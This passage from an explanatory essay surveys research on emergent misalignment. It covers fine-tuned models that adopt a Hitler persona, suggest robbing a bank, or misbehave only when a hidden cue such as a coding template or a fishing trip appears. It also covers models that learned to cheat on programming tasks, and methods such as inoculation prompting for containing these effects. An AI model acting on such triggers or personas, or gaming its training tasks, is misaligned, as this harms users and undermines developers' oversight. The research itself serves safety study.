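Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also cause misalignment. In a later experiment by Betley and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers to personal questions that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as its favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format, and the data also contained 3,000 ordinary examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when questions asked for this format, models trained this way said their name was Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions. They behaved normally when questions did not ask for the format.

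The broad rule is simpler here because "Answer as Hitler would" predicts all 90 answers, whereas the narrow rule has to list them. Hitler is a good guess about who would give these answers, but the rule also predicts many others that nobody wanted the model to learn.

Tan and colleagues found that training data with a weaker connection to misalignment can still cause it. They trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This made the model more likely to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while training it to express popular tastes did not. No obvious simple rule links a taste for bad music to malice, so describing the examples in ordinary English may be a poor guide to what a model will learn from them.

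Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law, science and car maintenance. Training on bad advice in any one of these areas caused broad misalignment, and more of it than training on insecure code did. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

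Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, giving its answers higher scores when they were wrong. The model became misaligned even though it never saw a malicious response written by anyone else. A score carries much less information than a written example, which suggests that training needs to specify very little to bring out broad misalignment.

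### Looking for an equally good fit with less spread

If both the broad and the narrow rule fit the data, a model might learn the narrow one by chance in some training runs. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a run in which the model fitted the training data at least as well as in another run but behaved better on other questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which controls the size of the training steps at each stage.

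When tested on only 24 questions, some runs seemed to fit the financial advice well without the behaviour spreading to other topics. Their alignment scores were 16 or 17 points higher out of 100 than those of runs that fitted the advice less well. The largest such gap shrank to about 4 points on 200 general questions and about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful topics. Average alignment scores on these larger sets were only 34 and 18, so no run came close to confining the behaviour to financial advice. Runs that fitted the advice better generally behaved worse elsewhere.

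This is weak evidence that no narrow solution exists. Zhang and colleagues tried the schedules on only one model and one dataset, and they acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same solution. Changing the step size also gives the model no information about where the advice should stop applying.

The model's tendencies before harmful fine-tuning partly explain which questions go wrong afterwards, but much of the pattern remains unexplained. After only its first stage of training, the model already does worse on some questions than on others. On the larger question sets, its scores at that stage had an average correlation of about 0.3 with its scores after harmful fine-tuning. The network's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in later scores.

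Fine-tuning changed the network's activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated questions. The changes were more similar for questions whose activity had overlapped more with that of the training prompts before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model trained without varied, clearly distinguishable examples cannot learn where a new way of responding should stop. This agrees with the calculation above, in which ordinary conversations in the training data justified adding the extra condition.

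### Why the broad rule is easy to learn

One explanation is that the general solution is simpler for the network. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared broad and narrow solutions directly and, according to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, found that the broad one is easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, which also summarises their work, adds that the broad solution consistently reaches a lower loss on the narrow training data. If so, the training objective slightly favours the solution that spreads beyond the narrow task.

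Another explanation is that the model could already imitate a villain before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into many distinct patterns called features. They looked for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning, then added or subtracted each one while the model was running. Ten had a strong effect. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

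OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests predicting the effects of fine-tuning by asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how they would behave elsewhere. For example, a person who secretly puts flaws in other people's code probably behaves badly in other ways too.

More recent work on open models supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by strengthening individual features. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

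The persona account helps explain why the broad solution is simple. A model trained on thousands of stories about villains has something like a short word for "villain", but no equally short word for "someone who is malicious only when writing code". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions in a network before any harmful fine-tuning, and argues along these lines.

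The steering experiments are good evidence that persona features can cause the behaviour, but they do not prove that one persona explains all of it. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on different data misbehaved in different ways, and none of these patterns matched the effects of any single feature. For example, models trained on code talked more about control and privacy violations, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users further harmful advice.

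Fine-tuning may also weaken earlier safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes. Some evidence supports this. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions on a public website caused some misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the lowest-voted ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating them can restore good behaviour. But Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as in one that had, so losing that training cannot be the whole explanation.

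Some of the reported misalignment is a measurement error. The usual test has another language model grade the answers. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a small model, fine-tuned on fiction, that answered a question about scuba diving with a rambling story, and another that answered ordinary questions with database commands. The grader marked some of these answers as misaligned, although both models were carrying over a style or topic from their training rather than adopting malicious aims. When the researchers told the grader what each model had learned and asked it to ignore such cases, the measured rates of misalignment fell, and only traces of broad misalignment remained in the models trained on finance and fiction.

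In the comments on that post, Betley replied that the original team had checked many answers by hand and that their grader already set aside answers consisting of irrelevant code. He thought such errors mattered more for comparing the strength of emergent misalignment between models than for showing that it exists. This seems right for the insecure-code experiment, because a grader that scored stray code as malicious should also have given bad scores to the model trained on secure code, and that model showed no misalignment.

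Most of these experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or smaller open models, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. But the larger OpenAI models misbehaved more in Betley's original tests, so the problem may not disappear with scale.

### Keeping the behaviour narrow

The obvious way to contain a behaviour is to mix examples of ordinary behaviour into the training data. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset size fixed and varied the share of bad examples. Misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or 25% of the health advice was wrong. The toxic persona feature was already more active with 5% bad examples, when the usual tests still detected no misalignment.

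Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the misalignment had really gone. They trained a model on a mix of insecure code and helpful conversations, then asked it the usual questions, both plainly and with instructions to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers for this and other methods.

| Method | Model | Plain questions | Questions resembling the training data |
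|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code mixed with 80% ordinary conversation | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The mixed data ruled out "behave badly in general" but did not show where bad behaviour should stop. A plain question about boredom resembles the ordinary conversations. The same question with a coding template falls between the two sets of examples, and the models often treated it like a request for code. When they did, they misbehaved as broadly as before.

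The cue can be a natural one, such as the topic of fish. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes. Every fish dish contained poison, and every other dish was safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

Of the methods in the table, ordinary training afterwards worked best, and it can work with few examples. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment from insecure code to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5% with 120 examples of correct health advice. They did not repeat Dubiński and colleagues' test with coding cues, which found that a little misalignment remained even after 10,000 conversations.

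Another method, which Tan and colleagues call inoculation prompting, keeps the responses unchanged and explains them in the prompt. In a simple demonstration, they trained a model on mathematical answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every example. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English and often used capitals, so it had learned only one of the two habits that appeared together in every example.

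The proposed explanation is that the instruction already makes a Spanish answer highly probable, so training does little to change the model's general behaviour. Instructions that described the unwanted behaviour limited its spread, but a similar instruction that did not mention the flaws in the code did not.

Tan and colleagues trained the model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they removed the instruction, the model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. On these tests, it had learned almost exactly the narrow rule that plain fine-tuning fails to teach.

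However, the training instruction can become a trigger for the persona. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with the training instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction at test time, most of the resulting models said they were Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the training instruction, they did so almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" triggered the persona up to 90% of the time in some models, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered it in a substantial share of answers. A different training instruction worked much better, and only prompts very close to it triggered the persona.

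The side effect is smaller when a model learns from responses it wrote itself under the instruction. After GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, its misalignment under the training instruction was 11.6% if it had trained on its own responses and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced it. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the instruction was 3.1% when the data included the reasoning behind each wrong answer, 6.3% when the researchers removed that reasoning, and 18.4% when the responses came from a model that had not reasoned.

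This may be why inoculation has worked better in commercial training. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used it for Claude, and that in Anthropic's experiments it reduced by 75–90% the misalignment that models developed from learning to cheat on programming tasks. Those models learned from their own responses and reasoned throughout. But the tests did not include the training instruction, so they measured only the part of the problem that inoculation handles best.

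A developer who knows what the bad examples contained can test for the likely cues, but one who accidentally trained a model on a few poisonous fish recipes would have no reason to ask it about fishing trips.

### Good behaviour that does not spread far enough

Developers want good behaviour to generalise widely, but sometimes it stays narrow. In experiments, Anthropic gave chat-based safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. The training was consistent with both "behave well in conversations" and "behave well everywhere", and the models' behaviour was closer to the first.

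Wang and colleagues saw a milder case when they repaired the insecure-code model. Training it on correct health advice almost eliminated its malicious answers to general questions, but left it more likely to write insecure code than a model repaired with secure code. Inoculation can also suppress a behaviour that the developer wants to keep. In Tan and colleagues' demonstration, the instruction about Spanish made GPT-4.1, but not a smaller Qwen model, learn the capitals less well.

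In Anthropic's case, examples of good behaviour during agent tasks would have made "behave well only in conversations" a poor fit to the training data. But as with the coins in CoinRun, developers can add such variety only if they know what is missing.
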